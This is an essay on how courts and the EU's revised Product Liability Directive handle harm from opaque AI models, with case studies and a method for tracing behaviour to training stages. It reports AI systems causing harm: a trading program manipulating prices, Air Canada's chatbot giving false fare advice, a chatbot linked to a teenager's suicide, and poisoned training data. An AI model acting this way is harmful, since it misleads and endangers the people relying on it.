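Many laws depend on a defendant's state of mind. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) explains why opaque models make such laws hard to apply. In some market manipulation cases, for instance, the accuser must show that a trader meant to influence prices. Lawyers usually prove this with emails, phone recordings and cross-examination. If a trader instructs a learning program only to make money, and it finds a way to move prices, there may be no such evidence, because the trader never planned to move them. Courts have the same difficulty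 when they need to know the reasons for a decision or whether someone intended to discriminate.

Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, share this worry, because current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. A company might escape liability by giving a program a job that would require intent if an employee did it. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, answer that courts routinely infer intent from conduct or assign it to a company, so legal intent has never been simply a report of what was in someone's mind. This answer works well if a trader keeps using the program after colleagues warn him what it is doing, but it is less convincing the first time the program moves a price.

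Negligence claims don't require intent, but the victim normally has to show that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused the injury and that the harm was foreseeable. Huberman notes that a learning machine's harmful effects may be impossible to trace to wrongful conduct by its designers, manufacturers or users. Hilbert gives the example of a health chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous misinformation. The harm was easy to foresee, but the victim can't show that a particular setting or training decision produced the answer.

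She may also be able to prove carelessness by showing that a safer design existed. Hilbert cites the KORA child-safety benchmark, on which Grok 4 scored 0% for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90%. A claimant could use such a comparison without knowing how any of the models works. It would be weaker evidence against a developer whose model came out before the safer ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 77%, and OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody knew how to do better, because its earlier GPT-5.2 had scored 90%.

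*Through a Glass, Darkly* (Chesterman, 2020) separates the kinds of opacity that courts already know how to handle from the kind they don't. One familiar kind is secrecy. Police arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin in 2013, and the judge who sentenced him to six years cited his COMPAS score. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the software had calculated it. A court can order a company to produce this information, and it can ask an expert to explain a complicated system. For a deep network that even experts can't explain, Chesterman suggests that the law may need new kinds of explanation, may have to accept that some machine decisions have none, or could bar machines from making certain decisions.

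Lawmakers can also change what a victim has to prove. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to show that the defendant was at fault. A duty to disclose evidence helps when a company keeps that evidence secret. A presumption of defect helps when the evidence is available but nobody can interpret it, because the company loses unless it can show that its product was safe enough.

Bathaee rejects strict liability for AI. He argues that it is meant to encourage precautions, which a company can't take against decisions it can't foresee. He prefers legal tests that vary with the circumstances. If a person makes the decision with some help from AI, the ordinary rules can mostly stay. If the AI acts on its own, liability should depend on how transparent it was, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it.

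He underestimates what companies can do without foreseeing a model's particular decisions. He gives insurance as a classic example of a precaution, but an insurer only needs to know roughly how often things go wrong and how much they cost. A company that can't estimate even that could release its product to fewer people until it can.

### Europe's revised product liability law

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) combines all three approaches. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. The law firm Covington (2025) notes that the directive also covers psychological harm and expects it to lead to more claims.

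Suppose the software in an insulin pump recommends a dose that puts a patient in hospital, and she sues the manufacturer. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during normal use.

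Even if the company hands over everything, her experts may be unable to say why the network chose that dose. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, that it was likely to have caused her injury, or both, depending on what she can't prove. The court then presumes what she has shown to be likely, but the company can rebut that presumption, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes. She still has to produce some evidence beyond her injury and the product's opacity.

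The Directive leaves two large gaps. First, it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a person who loses a job or a loan because of a faulty model has to use other laws. Second, manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. A developer might argue that it applies to most faults inside a large network, but the argument should fail if ordinary testing would have revealed the dangerous behaviour, since testers can discover that a pump recommends overdoses without discovering why.

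Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, and the rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. The original text gave the cut-off as 9 December, but the EU has since corrected it. Only about a third of member states had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products remain under the previous rules, so courts will probably take years to settle how the presumptions work for AI.

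The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including for discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims of a discriminatory model can still sue under national law. They may also have the right to an explanation that the EU's highest court recognised in the Dun & Bradstreet case, although an explanation doesn't compensate them for their loss.

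### Cases in North America

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's false statement without needing to know how the chatbot worked. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him, wrongly, that he could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but they could apply its simple reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from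 a fixed page or a chatbot.

American courts have dealt with more serious harm, though mostly in the early stages of a case. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long, intimate conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway let his mother's main claims go ahead, including the claim that the product was defectively designed. She said she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech "at this stage". Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed technology knowing the risks. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

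In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him. The judge decided only that he could pursue the case on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used the tools. Hilbert overstates the ruling by reading it as holding a company liable for its hiring software.

The clearest finding against technology companies came in a social media case, *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in 2026 and awarded six million dollars. The judge had distinguished a platform's decisions to publish users' posts, which federal law protects, from its own design decisions, such as beauty filters and features that maximise time spent on it. The jurors could judge what the companies had designed, and what the companies knew about the designs' effects on children, without tracing how the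 software produced each recommendation.

Hilbert, who has testified as an expert in litigation over social media and AI, sees one principle behind these cases. The people who choose a model's objective, its training data, where to deploy it and what to ask it should each be liable according to how specific their intention was and what they could foresee. This principle helps lawyers decide where to look for evidence. But Hilbert also says that the chain of human intentions never breaks, which is true of every product and doesn't tell a court how to divide the damages. For example, an engineer who trained a model to predict the next word had an intention that is equally consistent with helpful and dangerous answers. Hilbert accepts that how to divide responsibility among several companies is unsolved.

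### Tracing behaviour to a stage of training

Companies often build on one another's models, so it would help a court to know whose training produced a harmful answer. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, try to find out by asking how the finished model would have behaved if a certain stage of its training had never happened. They define the effect of a stage as

performance of the actual model − performance of the model trained without that stage's updates

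They usually measure performance by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.

In the earlier one-weight example, w starts at 0.5, the input is 2, the desired output is 3 and the step size is 0.05. Suppose one company carries out the first training step and another carries out the second.

| Steps carried out | Final weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.14 | 2.28 |
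| Only the second company's | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Only the first company's | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |

The first company's step raised the weight by 0.4, but leaving that step out lowers the final weight by only 0.24, because the second company's step then makes a larger correction.

Retraining a large model repeatedly, leaving out each stage in turn, would be very expensive, so Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how a change made at one step grows or shrinks during later steps. In the example, the curvature of the error (how fast its slope changes) is 8, so the second step multiplies any earlier difference in the weight by 1 − 0.05 × 8, or 0.6. A difference of 0.4 therefore becomes 0.24, which is exactly right. In a real network the curvature changes during training, so the result is only approximate.

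For a stage with many steps, they add up the effects of the separate steps. If both steps in the example were one stage, this would give 0.24 + 0.24, or 0.48, but leaving out both would change the weight by 0.64. A court also couldn't use such numbers directly to divide damages, because each company's step accounts for 0.24 of the change and the remaining 0.16 belongs to neither alone.

The method did well in small tests. Zhang and colleagues removed every picture of the digit 4 from a set of handwritten numbers and inserted a single 4 at one training step. The method rated that step as strongly helpful for recognising 4s. In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned a language model to detect toxic comments and looked for the training stages in which it had learned to associate toxicity with words about race, gender or religion. When they retrained the model without the three stages that had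 contributed most, it relied less on those words.

They also checked their estimates against full retraining, in experiments with three stages.

| Task | Correlation between estimated and actual effects, by stage |
|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 0.55, 0.70, 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.86, 0.98, 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93, 0.98, 0.74 |

A high correlation means that the method is good at identifying which test examples a stage affected more. It doesn't mean that the estimated effects are the right size, because the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were half the true effect.

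The possible error for a training stage grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows it, so the method is most dependable for late stages. This is a problem in disputes about language models, because the original developer does most of the training first and a customer may fine-tune the model afterwards. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the method can work on large models. The method is also less effective when somebody scatters harmful examples evenly through the training data, as a saboteur might.

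Even a perfect result would identify a cause without establishing who was to blame. If fine-tuning on a hospital's records made a model worse for some patients, the hospital might have been careless, or the developer might have assured the hospital that fine-tuning was safe.

### Responsibility for the missing explanation

The method needs a record of the training updates and the settings that produced them. Major checkpoints might allow a rough reconstruction, but if a developer keeps no records, it may be impossible to find out which stage caused a harm. The developer would then be responsible for the lack of an explanation, whether or not its model was at fault.

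These two responsibilities can fall on different organisations. Houston's school district was responsible for using secret scores to decide which teachers to dismiss, and SAS was responsible for the secrecy, though the district accepted it by signing the contract. An organisation can also have only the second responsibility. In the nH Predict case, UnitedHealth would have to answer for any delay in producing its documents even if its physicians had made every decision properly.

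A developer can also be responsible for a harm but not for everything that remains unknown about it. Suppose the insulin pump's maker kept all its records, gave them to the court and paid for independent experts, who still couldn't explain the dose. The company may have to compensate the patient because its product was unsafe. It would be unfair to also accuse it of hiding the cause, unless it could have used a more understandable model that worked equally well.

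The law doesn't yet draw this line very clearly. Under the EU's Directive, a company has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that never recorded its training has no training records to disclose. The patient would have to rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively hard to prove. If courts treated missing records like withheld ones, a company might sometimes have to pay for an injury that its model didn't cause. That would be harsh, but the company could have avoided it by keeping the records, which the patient had no way of doing.
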